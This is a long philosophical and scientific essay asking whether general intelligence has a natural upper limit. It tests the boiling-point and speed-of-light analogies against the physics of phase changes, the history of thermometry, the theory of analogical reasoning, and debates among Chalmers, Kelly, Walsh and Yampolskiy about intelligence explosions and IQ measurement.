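# Does general intelligence have a natural upper limit, as water has a boiling point?

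## What does it mean to say that intelligence has an upper limit?

An upper limit on intelligence would be a level of mental ability that no mind could exceed, whatever it was made of. Whether there is a limit, and how high it is, matters most for forecasts about machines. If the limit is only a little above the cleverest humans, people could still follow what the best possible machine was doing. If it is far above them, or if there is no limit, machines could one day surpass people in intelligence roughly as much as people surpass mice.

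People who argue that intelligence has an upper limit often compare it to water heated in a pan. The water's temperature rises to about 100 degrees Celsius (at sea level) and stops there, and a bigger flame only boils the water away faster. On this view, adding brain tissue, computer chips or training raises intelligence up to some fixed point, after which adding more raises it no further. The comparison is common and has no known author. Named writers tend to choose a different physical limit. The philosopher Colin McGinn compares maximum intelligence to the speed of light (McGinn (2025), in *Limits of Intelligence*), and the novelist Hugh Howey compares it to the speed that no object in space can exceed (Howey, in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*).

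### Where the question comes from

Much of the modern interest in this question goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1966). Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

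Four decades later, the philosopher David Chalmers took up the passage in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument that AI+ would lead to AI++ relies on a proportionality thesis, the claim that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, and superintelligence means 100 times the human level, then 49 generations are enough, because 1.1 to the power of 49 is about 107.

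So the argument does not require unlimited intelligence, but it does require room above the human level. If the ceiling were twice human ability, the same series would end after seven generations. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics probably forbid endless growth, but he thinks the argument still works because human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit.

He also lists what could stop the explosion. The obstacles that bear on an upper limit are the ones he calls structural:

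- **Limits in intelligence space.** Humans already stand at or near the top.
- **Failure of takeoff.** Higher levels exist, but humans are not clever enough to build anything that occupies them.
- **Diminishing returns.** Each generation improves on the last by less, say by 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5.

Chalmers also allows for correlation obstacles (programming ability might increase greatly without improving scientific or social problem-solving) and manifestation obstacles (a disaster, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to build the next machine). He thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation or active prevention.

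Diminishing returns do not imply an upper limit on intelligence, though they are easy to mistake for one. Multiplied together, Chalmers's endless series of shrinking gains adds only about 21 per cent to the starting level. From outside, that would look just like a plateau, a stretch over which more input brings no rise. But a different method of design might produce further gains. Chalmers mentions "hill-leaping", in which a designer spots a promising region some distance off and goes straight there. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, but he doubts that they take effect early. He suggests that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person is small on most scales, yet it was enough to separate designing a computer from designing nothing of importance.

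Others are less persuaded. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth. This objection could succeed even if intelligence had no maximum. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, on his website The Technium, lists limitless expansion of intelligence among the assumptions for which he sees no evidence. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research organisation Forethought, improvement can become infinitely steep within a finite time only if the time each round takes shrinks towards zero; fast-growing gains are not enough. An explosion in Good's sense doesn't require infinitely steep improvement, only a very large increase in intelligence.

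### Three things that "intelligence" can mean

McGinn's second argument relies less on physics. He says nobody will ever become massively better at checkers than a good human player, because there is only so much to the game. He argues that reality is limited in the same way, on a larger scale. It holds a limited number of truths, so a mind that had grasped them all could not become more intelligent.

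McGinn's inference from how much there is to know to how able a mind can be is rather hasty. Two students can know the same algebra at the end of the year even if one learned it in a week and the other took the whole year. Whether McGinn has found a limit on *intelligence* depends on what the word means, and writers on the subject use it in at least three ways.

When psychologists talk about general intelligence, they usually have human test scores in mind. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the common factor behind this is called *g*. Chalmers reports that many intelligence researchers accept *g*, while the statistician Cosma Shalizi has argued that it is a statistical artefact. Either way, *g* describes a pattern among humans. Chalmers points out that abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines, so a limit on *g*, if there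 is one, would not necessarily apply to machines.

AI theorists often prefer a definition of intelligence that doesn't mention humans. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) uses one he developed with Shane Legg, which defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Breadth is essential to this definition, and Hutter notes that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could do nothing but play chess. The mathematical version gives every agent a number between zero and one, its expected performance averaged over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run exactly.

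The remaining sense of intelligence is sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gets out of each piece of evidence. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives the example of driving, which a teenager learns in under 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have logged millions of hours. The essay adds that some people consider true intelligence to be more or less the same thing as sample efficiency. The AI researcher François Chollet formally defines intelligence using a related idea, skill gained relative to experience.

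How well the checkers argument works depends on the definition of intelligence. If intelligence is success at goals, perfect play is the upper limit in checkers. If intelligence is efficiency in learning, we learn little from perfect play, because one perfect player may have lost many more games than another while learning. It is not clear that the argument applies to *g* at all.

### Absolute and conditional bounds

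An upper bound is a value that a quantity cannot exceed. It is *absolute* if it holds whatever resources and surroundings a system has, as the speed of light limits a spacecraft however powerful its engine. It is *conditional* if it depends on them, as a car's top speed depends on its engine.

A system may be able to reach a bound, or it may only be able to get closer and closer. Hutter has two tidy examples. In tic-tac-toe there are strategies that nobody can improve on, and a simple program can learn one by playing against itself. Chess has a perfect strategy too: follow every line of play to the end of the game, then choose the move that does best against the best replies. But the computation is so large that in practice programs can only approach perfect play. (Hutter allows that the universe might contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, though probably not for a perfect player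 of Go.)

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (how to get AI systems to do what people intend), whether intelligence has an upper bound. Christiano said it depends on what one means, and compared the question to asking for an upper bound on strength. He thought there was probably no bound if the program can be any size and use any amount of computation. In that case, he said, there are "arbitrarily smart input output functionalities", meaning that for any way of turning questions into answers, a smarter one exists.

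The answer changes if the amount of computation is fixed, because there are then only finitely many possible programs. For example, if each operation comes from a list of ten, there are 10 × 10 × 10, or a thousand, programs of three operations. Christiano's example was a budget of 10<sup>40</sup> operations, which allows vastly more programs, but still a finite number. Whatever score is used to rank them, at least one program must have the highest score, so for a fixed budget some program is the smartest (perhaps in a tie).

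This argument is about as secure as any in this area, but it establishes little. It does not show which program is best or how intelligent that program is, and a different program may be best under a different definition of "best". The limit also depends on the budget, since a larger budget admits more programs, one of which may be smarter.

Christiano then considered a case where the goal is also fixed, and a small box somewhere in the universe has to choose actions to achieve it. Some way of responding to what the box observes must be the best one, and in that sense he accepted an upper bound even without a limit on computation. This is compatible with his first answer, because there can be a best way to pursue one goal in one setting and still be endless harder problems. But he did not think that anything physical could reach this bound, because responding in the best way would almost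 certainly involve simulating every universe the box might be in, which would be hopelessly slow.

A cruder argument for a conditional bound comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man in a closed room answers questions in Chinese by following written rules that he does not understand. Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* counts speed as part of intelligence and asks how much intelligence a program can deliver per operation. If better programming could raise that figure indefinitely, the man, working by hand, could keep up with a live conversation or outpace it. The article treats this as absurd and concludes that the figure has a maximum. That seems right, but a maximum per operation does not limit how many operations a program can perform.

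### Four separate questions

Besides asking whether intelligence has a limit, we can ask what the limit would depend on, how far above humans it would lie, and whether intelligence would level off gradually on reaching it or change in kind. People who argue by analogy tend to settle the first question and then assume answers to the rest.

An upper limit on intelligence could follow from physical law and still depend on what the intelligent system is made of. Neurons communicate through noisy chemical exchanges, and the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin says in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* that information, noise and energy are linked at the level of thermodynamics. The article raises the question of whether this caps the intelligence of anything built from neurons, from praying mantises to primates. If it does, a machine without neurons would have its own limits, which might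 be higher or lower.

McGinn and Howey both start from nearly the same comparison with the speed of light, but they reach very different estimates of how far humans are from the limit. McGinn speculates that humans are about nine tenths of the way to the maximum, while Howey expects computers to hit a limit like ours "at some multiple beyond us". Both base their estimates on something other than the speed of light. McGinn relies on a judgement that science, logic and morality are largely finished, which he admits many people find incredible. Howey relies on chess programs, whose ratings passed those of human champions and then began to rise more slowly.

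Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to come close to an upper bound on intelligence so recently. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that there are limits and bottlenecks but no reason to expect AI to run into them near the human range. Hutter doubts that humans are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, but says he cannot rule it out.

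When water boils, its temperature stops rising and it turns to vapour. Intelligence could level off without a similar change in kind, as when a chess program approaches perfect play. James Miles, who writes on the implications of evolutionary theory, does propose an abrupt change in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), but places it below the upper limit. In his account, natural selection holds animal intelligence under a low ceiling, since cleverer animals are better at cheating and their groups stay small. Humans broke through in a single evolutionary discontinuity that brought language and very large societies. Selection then stopped favouring greater intelligence, which left a second ceiling at roughly the present human level. Miles's biology is speculative, but even if it is right, the second ceiling is only where natural selection stopped raising intelligence, and engineering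 need not stop there.

Intelligence might also change in kind at some point without having an upper limit nearby. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* suggests that general intelligence could be something a system either has or lacks, like Turing-completeness, the property of a computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. A reader replied that very simple devices are already Turing-complete, and that there is no further threshold of that sort above them. If minds follow the same pattern, humans have already crossed the only such threshold, and a more intelligent machine would differ from them in degree, though possibly by a large amount.

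## What kind of limit is a boiling point, and does the comparison hold?

A kilogram of water at 20 °C needs about 334 kilojoules of heat to reach 100 °C. Turning all of it into steam takes another 2,257 kilojoules, nearly seven times as much, and the temperature stays at 100 °C throughout. A burner that puts one kilowatt into the water would bring it to a boil in less than six minutes and boil it all away in about 38 more. A two-kilowatt burner would halve both times, but the water would still boil at 100 °C. These figures follow from the constants in OpenStax's *10.3 Phase Transitions*, a chapter of a chemistry textbook.

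Water can get hotter than 100°C once it has turned to steam, which people who compare intelligence to boiling water usually leave out. In an open pan the steam drifts off, but if it stays over the heat at the same pressure, its temperature rises again. It warms faster than the liquid did, because heating a kilogram of steam takes only 1.84 kilojoules per degree, compared with 4.18 for liquid water.

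### Why the temperature stops rising

Molecules in a liquid attract one another, but at any temperature some of them move fast enough to escape. In a closed container, the escaped molecules collect as vapour above the liquid until as many return each second as leave. The pressure of the vapour at that point is the liquid's vapour pressure. It rises with temperature because a larger share of the molecules in a hotter liquid can escape.

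Water boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the air around it. Added heat then pulls the molecules apart instead of making them move faster. Temperature depends on the molecules' average speed, so it stays constant until the liquid has gone.

Only one of these two pressures depends on the water. The other depends on where the pan is. In Leadville, Colorado, about 10,200 feet above sea level, the air pressure is typically 68 kilopascals instead of the usual 101.3, and water boils at about 90 °C. For other pressures we can use the Clausius-Clapeyron equation, which relates any two pressures to the temperatures at which a liquid boils under them:

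ln(P<sub>2</sub> / P<sub>1</sub>) = (ΔH / R) × (1/T<sub>1</sub> − 1/T<sub>2</sub>)

Here ΔH is the heat needed to vaporise one mole of the liquid (40.67 kilojoules for water at 100 °C), R is the gas constant (8.3145 joules per mole per kelvin), and the temperatures are in kelvins. If the pressure doubles from one atmosphere to two, the equation gives a boiling point of about 121 °C. On the summit of Everest, where the air pressure is roughly a third of that at sea level, it gives about 71 °C.

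Water's boiling point rises with pressure up to 374 °C at 218 atmospheres, according to OpenStax's *13.5 Phase Changes*. The boiling curve ends there, at what physicists call the critical point. The IAPWS, the international body for the properties of water and steam, gives the critical temperature as 647.096 kelvins, just under 374 °C. Straub, Watanabe and Hill put the critical pressure at 22.064 megapascals.

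Above the critical temperature there is no liquid water at any pressure. Enough pressure makes the gas as dense as a liquid, but it never condenses. The heat needed for boiling also falls as the temperature rises, from 44.01 kilojoules per mole at room temperature to 40.67 at 100 °C and zero at the critical point. So if the pressure is high enough, water can go from cold and dense to hot and thin without boiling.

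A boiling point is a limit on how hot a particular liquid can get at a particular pressure, not on temperature in general.

### Three things the comparison could mean

Someone who says that intelligence has a boiling point might mean only that it will reach a plateau, where adding more brings no improvement. Intelligence could easily reach such a plateau and later rise above it. OpenStax's chemistry chapter describes a beaker of ice that warms from −12 °C to 0 °C within ten minutes, then stays at 0 °C long afterward while still absorbing heat. Someone who stopped watching then might conclude that water gets no warmer, but once all the ice has melted, the temperature rises to 22.2 °C.

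Plateaus can also use up most of the input. In one of the chapter's worked examples, turning 135 grams of ice at −15 °C into steam at 120 °C takes 416 kilojoules. About 350 of these, or 84 per cent, go into melting the ice and boiling the water, during which the temperature doesn't change. If intelligence behaved like this, a long and expensive period without progress would be weak evidence of how much progress was still to come.

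The comparison might instead mean that intelligence has a conditional bound, a ceiling that moves when conditions change, which is the closest match to the physics. Turning up the flame under an open pot of boiling water doesn't make the water hotter, but a pressure cooker does, because water under pressure stays liquid above 100 °C. Similarly, giving a machine more of the same input might fail to raise its intelligence where a different design would succeed. Anyone who found such a ceiling would still have to work out which conditions it depended on and whether anyone could change them.

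The comparison might instead mean that intelligence undergoes something like a phase change, so that beyond a certain point more input produces something other than more intelligence, as more heat turns boiling water into steam instead of making it hotter. Whether minds change in kind at some threshold is a separate question. But a phase change doesn't set an upper limit either, since steam can get much hotter than boiling water. The change also doesn't have to be abrupt under all conditions, because above the critical pressure water passes gradually from a liquid-like state to a gas-like one.

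So the boiling point gives no support for an absolute bound. The speed of light is a much better comparison for that claim, and special relativity explains why it is a limit. The energy needed to accelerate an object with mass grows without limit as its speed approaches that of light, so the object can get closer and closer to the speed of light but never reach it. At 99 per cent of that speed, an object's energy of motion is about 6 times the energy contained in its mass at rest, and at 99.9 per cent it is about 21 times.

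The same theory puts no limit on the object's energy, which keeps rising as its speed levels off. Intelligence might also have a limit on one measure but not on another. A student's mark can't exceed 100 per cent, but the student could keep getting full marks on harder and harder exams. So even if the comparison with light were a good one, we would still have to say which quantity has the limit.

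### The published arguments

Kelly gives the most general form of the argument from physics in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). He writes that, as far as science knows, no physical dimension is infinite, including temperature, space, time and speed. He concludes that reason is probably finite too, and asks what evidence there is that the limit isn't at our own level or just above it.

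The premise is weaker than it sounds, partly because "finite" can mean either that no value of a quantity is infinite or that the quantity has a maximum. Every whole number is finite, but there is no largest one. Similarly, everything in the universe could have a finite temperature without there being a highest possible temperature. Kelly's argument needs each of these quantities to have a maximum.

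Speed has an upper limit. Temperature has a minimum, absolute zero, at −273.15 °C, but physicists have not established a maximum. People sometimes cite the Planck temperature, about 1.4 × 10<sup>32</sup> kelvins. At that temperature, particles would have so much energy that describing them would take a quantum theory of gravity, and physicists have no accepted one. Current theory therefore no longer works at the Planck temperature, and nobody knows whether anything could be hotter. Cosmologists also don't know whether the whole universe is finite, although the part we can observe is.

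A longer and better list of finite quantities might not help much, because it isn't obvious that intelligence belongs on it. Kelly's first objection to the idea of superhuman AI is that intelligence is not a single dimension. He compares it to a symphony, whose instruments differ in pitch and tone as well as loudness. That makes it odd to argue from temperature and speed, which are each a single dimension. He is aware of this difficulty and restates his conclusion to say that every dimension of thinking has its own limit. But then he needs a reason for each limit, and the fact that temperature is finite is not a reason to think that memory or skill in planning has a maximum.

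McGinn mentions the speed of light only in a brief aside to a thought experiment. He starts from an episode of *Star Trek* about the Organians, beings of pure thought and energy who are supposed to be as far above humans as humans are above amoebas. He asks us to imagine super-Organians, who make the Organians look like amoebas, and then another species that outdoes the super-Organians. At some point the progression starts to seem far-fetched, and he suggests that beings like the Organians might have reached the limit of intelligence. The comparison with the speed of light helps the reader picture such a limit, but it isn't evidence that there is one. He argues for a limit on the grounds that reality, like checkers, holds only so much to know.

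McGinn also discusses a limit that doesn't come from physics, which he takes from his reading of the philosopher Thomas Nagel. On this view, people can learn all about a bat's brain and still not know what it is like to be a bat, however cleverly they think. McGinn adds that they would know if someone gave them the bat's experiences. The limit is therefore conditional, and it arguably applies to what a mind can know more than to how intelligent it is. McGinn accepts that the argument does not settle the general question.

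The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues from physical laws rather than by analogy. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) argues that machine intelligence will probably not run away exponentially, though he expects machines to surpass humans. He points out that nothing can accelerate past the speed of light, and that nobody can know both the position and the momentum of a particle with complete accuracy, or say for certain when a radioactive atom will decay. Any thinking machine will have to obey these laws.

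This is a better argument than Kelly's because it doesn't assume that intelligence resembles speed. A computer's signals can't travel faster than light, which covers only about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. But this directly limits only how quickly the parts of a machine can communicate. Deriving a limit on intelligence takes further steps, including some account of how much computation a given level of intelligence needs. Walsh doesn't attempt this, and he thinks the limits for electronic or quantum machines are probably much higher than the biological and chemical limits of human brains.

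Walsh also argues, more tentatively, from Dunbar's number, a limit of between 100 and 250 stable relationships in human social groups. The number is based on the tendency of primate species with larger brains to live in larger groups. Walsh suggests that intelligence, another complex phenomenon, may have limits that emerge in a similar way.

Dunbar's number, a limit on how many people one person can know well, is much more like a boiling point than like the speed of light. It comes from an observed link between brain size and group size in primates, and no fundamental theory implies it. It also depends on conditions, since a primate with a larger brain would be expected to have a larger group. And people have found ways around it. Laws, written records and job titles let millions of strangers run a country together, even if none of them knows more than a couple of hundred of the others well.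 If intelligence has limits like this, we should expect some of them to change with the surroundings.

### When does an analogy support a conclusion?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the basic form of arguments by analogy. Two things are alike in some known respects, and one of them has a further feature, so the other probably has it too.

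Far too many weak arguments fit this form. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets may well have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they go round the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but it is hard to see how they make life likely. The encyclopedia also gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" has the same logical properties as "is the same length as", so swans are in one respect analogous to line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that gives us no reason to expect line segments of the same length to do so.

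The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter requirements in 1966. The two things must share features that we can observe. In the familiar case, those features must be causally connected to the further feature we want to infer. And the unfamiliar case must not turn out to lack anything essential to that connection.

Many philosophers think this is a little too strict. Mathematicians reason well by analogy about things that have no causes. Benjamin Franklin knew of twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and he was right to predict in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this one. Paul Bartha therefore requires only a clear connection between the properties in the familiar case, causal or not, and no critical difference between the two cases.

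John Norton doubts that any general rule can tell good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he argues that bare analogy "authorizes too many inferences", and that more elaborate schemes never quite fix this problem. He thinks a good analogy depends on particular facts about the two things being compared. When Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, he inferred that the moon has mountains, because mountain tops on Earth catch the sun in the same way. The inference works because light and shadow behave alike in both places. Bartha replies in *Norton's material theory of analogy* that this account covers only some cases, and that both facts and general criteria are needed.

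We don't have to settle that dispute to test the comparison with boiling. On any of these views it matters whether whatever stops the temperature from rising has a counterpart in minds. Hesse liked to set out analogies in two columns, and the boiling comparison looks like this:

| Water in a pan | Intelligence |
|---|---|
| Heat goes in | Brain tissue, chips or training go in |
| Temperature rises | Intelligence rises |
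| Vapour pressure rises with temperature | No known counterpart |
| The surroundings exert a pressure of their own | No known counterpart |
| Once the two pressures are equal, all further heat goes into separating molecules | No known counterpart |
| Temperature stops rising | Intelligence stops rising (the conclusion) |

The first two rows match, which makes the comparison persuasive. But many things rise when we add something to them, and most have no boiling point. The next three rows explain the plateau, and their right-hand cells are empty.

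For intelligence to have a limit like a boiling point, something would have to grow as a mind becomes more intelligent, until it matches some condition outside the mind and then absorbs everything we add. The burden of coordination is one candidate. A larger brain or computer has more parts, which have to exchange more messages over longer distances. If every new part eventually used all its capacity to communicate with the others, adding parts would achieve nothing. There is some evidence of a burden like this in animals. A blog post replying to Kelly, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, says that in a complex enough brain the nerve fibres would be too slow for an animal that has to survive in the wild.

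The overhead of coordinating a system's parts is a serious reason to expect diminishing returns, but it isn't much like boiling. It grows gradually, and there is no obvious level at which it suddenly takes up all of the system's capacity. It also depends on what the parts are made of and how they are connected. A machine with faster connections would run into it later, so this limit would again depend on how the system is built.

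Another difference, which seems critical in Bartha's sense, is that energy is conserved. Heat that enters the pan without raising the water's temperature must go into making steam. This is why the plateau is so flat, and why we can calculate how long it will last. Study time and computing power don't behave like that. A student who reads the same page for the tenth time may learn nothing, and the effort doesn't turn into anything else. So even if more effort did stop producing more intelligence, we would have no reason to expect the gains to stop at a definite point, or the extra effort to change the mind into something new.

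The comparison with the speed of light has the same gap. Speed has a maximum because each further gain takes more energy than the last, and the energy required becomes infinite at a known speed. For the comparison to hold, someone would have to show that the resources needed to increase intelligence also become infinite at some finite level. McGinn doesn't try to show this, but his case doesn't depend on it.

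### A limit could be very high

Even if one of these arguments is right and intelligence has a maximum, we still wouldn't know where it is. Similarly, if all we know about a liquid is that it has a boiling point, we can't say whether it would boil in a freezer or stay liquid on a hot summer's day. At ordinary pressure, nitrogen boils at −196 °C, acetone at 56.5 °C and water at 100 °C.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a direct reply to Walsh, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) agrees that physical and theoretical limits to intelligence "definitely exist", and he had listed many of them in earlier work. But he argues that they may be so far off that no machine ever gets near them, in which case an intelligence explosion would look the same to us as it would if there were no limits. He also suggests that the physical constants behind the limits might change over time, which is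 speculative, but his reply doesn't depend on it.

Yampolskiy and Walsh also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh, like Chalmers, uses a series in which each improvement is half the size of the last, so endless improvements add up to a limited gain. Yampolskiy answers with a series whose terms shrink more slowly, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, and whose sum eventually passes any number.

Both are right about their own series, but nobody knows which of them intelligence would follow, if either. Yampolskiy's example offers less support for an explosion than it may seem to, because the total grows so slowly. It doesn't pass 10 until the 12,367th term, and passing 100 takes about 10<sup>43</sup> terms. At one term per second, that would take far longer than the age of the universe. A quantity with no upper bound can therefore look flat for as long as anyone observes it, and one with a very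 high bound can look unbounded. For a forecast, the rate of improvement over the next few steps may matter more than whether a limit exists.

The computer scientist Ed Felten gave Kelly a similar answer in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Felten goes through Kelly's five objections and observes that all of them could be true and superintelligence could still exist. It doesn't have to be unlimited, because "it only needs to outperform us". The many dimensions of intelligence don't rule it out either. Playing centre field in baseball takes several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Major-league centre fielders have physical limits, but Felten says that every one of them is far better than he is at each skill.

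The blog post on organic lunches agrees with Kelly that no mind could solve every conceivable problem. But it points out that he gives no positive evidence that the limit is near human intelligence, only an apparent lack of evidence that it is elsewhere. The post predicts that machines will have limits too, but well above ours, because evolution shaped the brain for surviving and reproducing in groups, while engineers can design a machine for thinking.

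Walsh is more cautious. He sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or near the limit, or that the limit is far above it. But he also expects AI to show that human intelligence is nothing special, just as Copernicus showed that the universe doesn't revolve around the Earth and Darwin showed that we differ little from apes. He uses this to argue that human-level intelligence isn't a tipping point after which growth runs away, but it gives at least as much reason to doubt that human-level intelligence is the maximum.

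### Who has to prove what?

A defender of the comparison can accept nearly all of this and still find the comparison useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, analogies often serve only to show that an idea deserves to be taken seriously. Charles Darwin said that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals and plants made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and then examined how many facts natural selection could explain. Franklin ended his list of similarities between lightning and electricity by calling for an experiment.

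The comparison works fairly well if it is only meant to show that a steady trend can stop without warning, for reasons that left no trace in the earlier data. Suppose someone who has never seen water boil measures a kilogram of it as it warms from 20 to 90 °C. Every 4.18 kilojoules raises the temperature by one degree, and nothing in the measurements suggests that this will change. Heating the water from 20 °C and boiling it all away takes 2,591 kilojoules. Extending the trend that far would give a temperature of 640 °C, but the liquid never gets past 100 °C.

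So the comparison puts some burden of proof on anyone who expects intelligence to grow without limit. They need some account of what drives the growth and why that driver will keep working, because past growth alone isn't enough evidence. Kelly is right to ask for this, and his complaint that people assume an infinite scale is fair where they do assume it.

But many people who worry about superintelligence don't assume it, and Chalmers's argument doesn't require it. Kelly also makes a limit at the human level look like the default when he asks what evidence we have that the limit is not us. Someone who thinks intelligence stops at or just above the human level has to give a reason for that, just as much as someone who proposes a limit a thousand times higher. A person who has never seen water boil should admit that the temperature might stop rising at some point, but they have no reason to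 expect it to stop at 91 °C just because 90 °C is the highest temperature they have measured.

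## Is there a scale of intelligence that could have a top?

We can ask whether there is a highest possible temperature because a degree now has a definite meaning. People built thermometers long before anyone could explain what a degree was, and they used boiling water to decide where to put the marks. The measurement of intelligence may still be at that stage. If so, whether intelligence has a maximum could depend on how we choose to measure it.

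### The thermometer with two boiling points

In the 1750s George Adams, instrument-maker to King George III, made a thermometer with two boiling points. He labelled about 204 °F "begins to boyle" and 212 °F "water boyles vehemently". A photograph of the thermometer is on the cover of *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang. Chang's *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (2007) traces the idea of two boiling points back to Isaac Newton.

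Thermometer makers needed fixed points, temperatures that anyone could reproduce. They could mark the level of the mercury in melting ice, mark it again in boiling water, and divide the distance between the marks into equal degrees. This works only if water always boils at the same temperature. By 1776 that seemed so doubtful that the Royal Society appointed a committee to investigate, chaired by the physicist Henry Cavendish.

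One of its members, Jean-André De Luc, had already found that the boiling point varied. He thought that the water touching a hot pan must be hotter than the rest, and he wanted to know how hot that water was when it turned to steam. The University of Cambridge's *De Luc's work on boiling* describes how he tried to bring all the water to that temperature. He heated it slowly in an oil bath, in a flask with a neck only about a centimetre wide so that little heat escaped from the surface. The water gave off occasional huge bubbles, and its temperature varied between 100 °C and just over 103 °C.

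De Luc suspected that dissolved air was making water boil at a lower temperature, so he shook a flask of water for four weeks to get the air out. The airless water reached 112.2 °C before it exploded into steam. Later experimenters went higher, and in 1869 Georg Krebs reached an estimated 200 °C at ordinary pressure. Chang tried some of these experiments himself and got water to 108 or 109 °C.

Water at its boiling point is hot enough for bubbles of steam to grow, but a bubble also needs somewhere to start, such as a pocket of air or a rough patch on the pan. Without one, the water stays liquid and keeps getting hotter.

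Oddly, the experimenters got these results with thermometers calibrated on the assumption that water boils at 100 °C. The University of Cambridge's *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* explains why this did little harm. Water reached the most extreme temperatures before it boiled, and cooled once it was boiling steadily. Ordinary water also contains air and ordinary pots are slightly dirty, so most people's water boiled close to 100 °C. In 1777 the committee recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. In 1842 François Marcet found that even when the water was above 105 °C, the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100 °C.

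Even the steam point turned out to depend on ordinary conditions. The University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* describes how John Aitken later filtered the dust out of the air and cooled steam below that point without fog forming.

### What Kelvin added

Two fixed points still don't determine what 50 degrees means. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can agree in ice and in steam but disagree in between, because the two liquids expand differently. We can't tell which is right from the thermometers alone.

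The best thermometers of the 1840s used air, and most other gases gave almost identical readings. But William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. In 1848, his paper *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* proposed one based on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. An engine gets work out of heat as the heat passes from something hot to something cold. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine uses steam or air. Thomson therefore defined his degrees so that a perfect engine would get the same amount of work from a unit of heat falling through one degree anywhere on the scale.

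In 1854 he adopted a simpler definition, which NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, gives as

T<sub>1</sub> / T<sub>2</sub> = Q<sub>1</sub> / Q<sub>2</sub>

Here Q<sub>1</sub> is the heat that a perfect engine takes in at the higher temperature T<sub>1</sub>, and Q<sub>2</sub> is the heat it gives out at the lower temperature T<sub>2</sub>. For example, a perfect engine running between boiling water (373 kelvins) and melting ice (273 kelvins) would give out 1,000 joules for every 1,366 it took in, and turn the other 366 into work. Nobody can build a perfect engine, but Thomson and James Joule used experiments on real gases to work out how much an air thermometer would differ from the new scale. At 300 °C the difference was only about 0.4 degrees.

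This made ratios of temperature meaningful. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* points out that a day at 90 °F is not twice as warm as one at 45 °F, since in Celsius the temperatures are 32.2 and 7.2 degrees. On Kelvin's scale the warmer day is about 9 per cent hotter, and that figure doesn't depend on where anyone chose to put zero.

### What an IQ score means

An IQ score compares a person's result on a test with those of a norm group, a large sample of people who took the same test. Test makers usually set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, at 15, so someone who scores 130 did better than about 98 per cent of the group. If everyone became twice as good at the test and the test makers drew up new norms, the average IQ would still be 100.

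People sometimes imagine a machine with an IQ of 10,000, but the number just means "extremely clever", because nobody could measure such a score. On the usual bell curve, an IQ of 200 already corresponds to about one person in 76 billion, far more people than are alive. An IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average and correspond to one person in a number more than 94,000 digits long, so no norm group could contain such a person and no test could pick them out.

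IQ tests also have a ceiling, the highest score they can register, but it isn't evidence of a ceiling on intelligence. The Mohs scale of hardness has a top score too. It ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which, and diamond gets 10 because it scratches all the others. That score doesn't rule out a material harder than diamond. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, other methods measure hardness on a scale where ratios make sense. Intelligence has no agreed method of that kind.

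The Mohs scale is what the psychologist S. S. Stevens called *ordinal* in 1946, in a classification that IEEE's *Measurement Theory* summarises. It puts things in order but doesn't measure how far apart they are. An IQ test also mainly puts people in order, and the equal-looking points between scores come from fitting the results to a bell curve. So we can't infer that the step from 100 to 120 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 120 to 140, or that someone with an IQ of 110 is 10 per cent more intelligent than average. We would need a different scale for Chalmers's series of machines, each 10 per cent more intelligent than the last.

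### Any unbounded score can be made bounded

Suppose we have a score for intelligence, s, which can be any positive number, however large. If only the order of the scores means anything, we can replace every s with s/(1 + s) and lose nothing:

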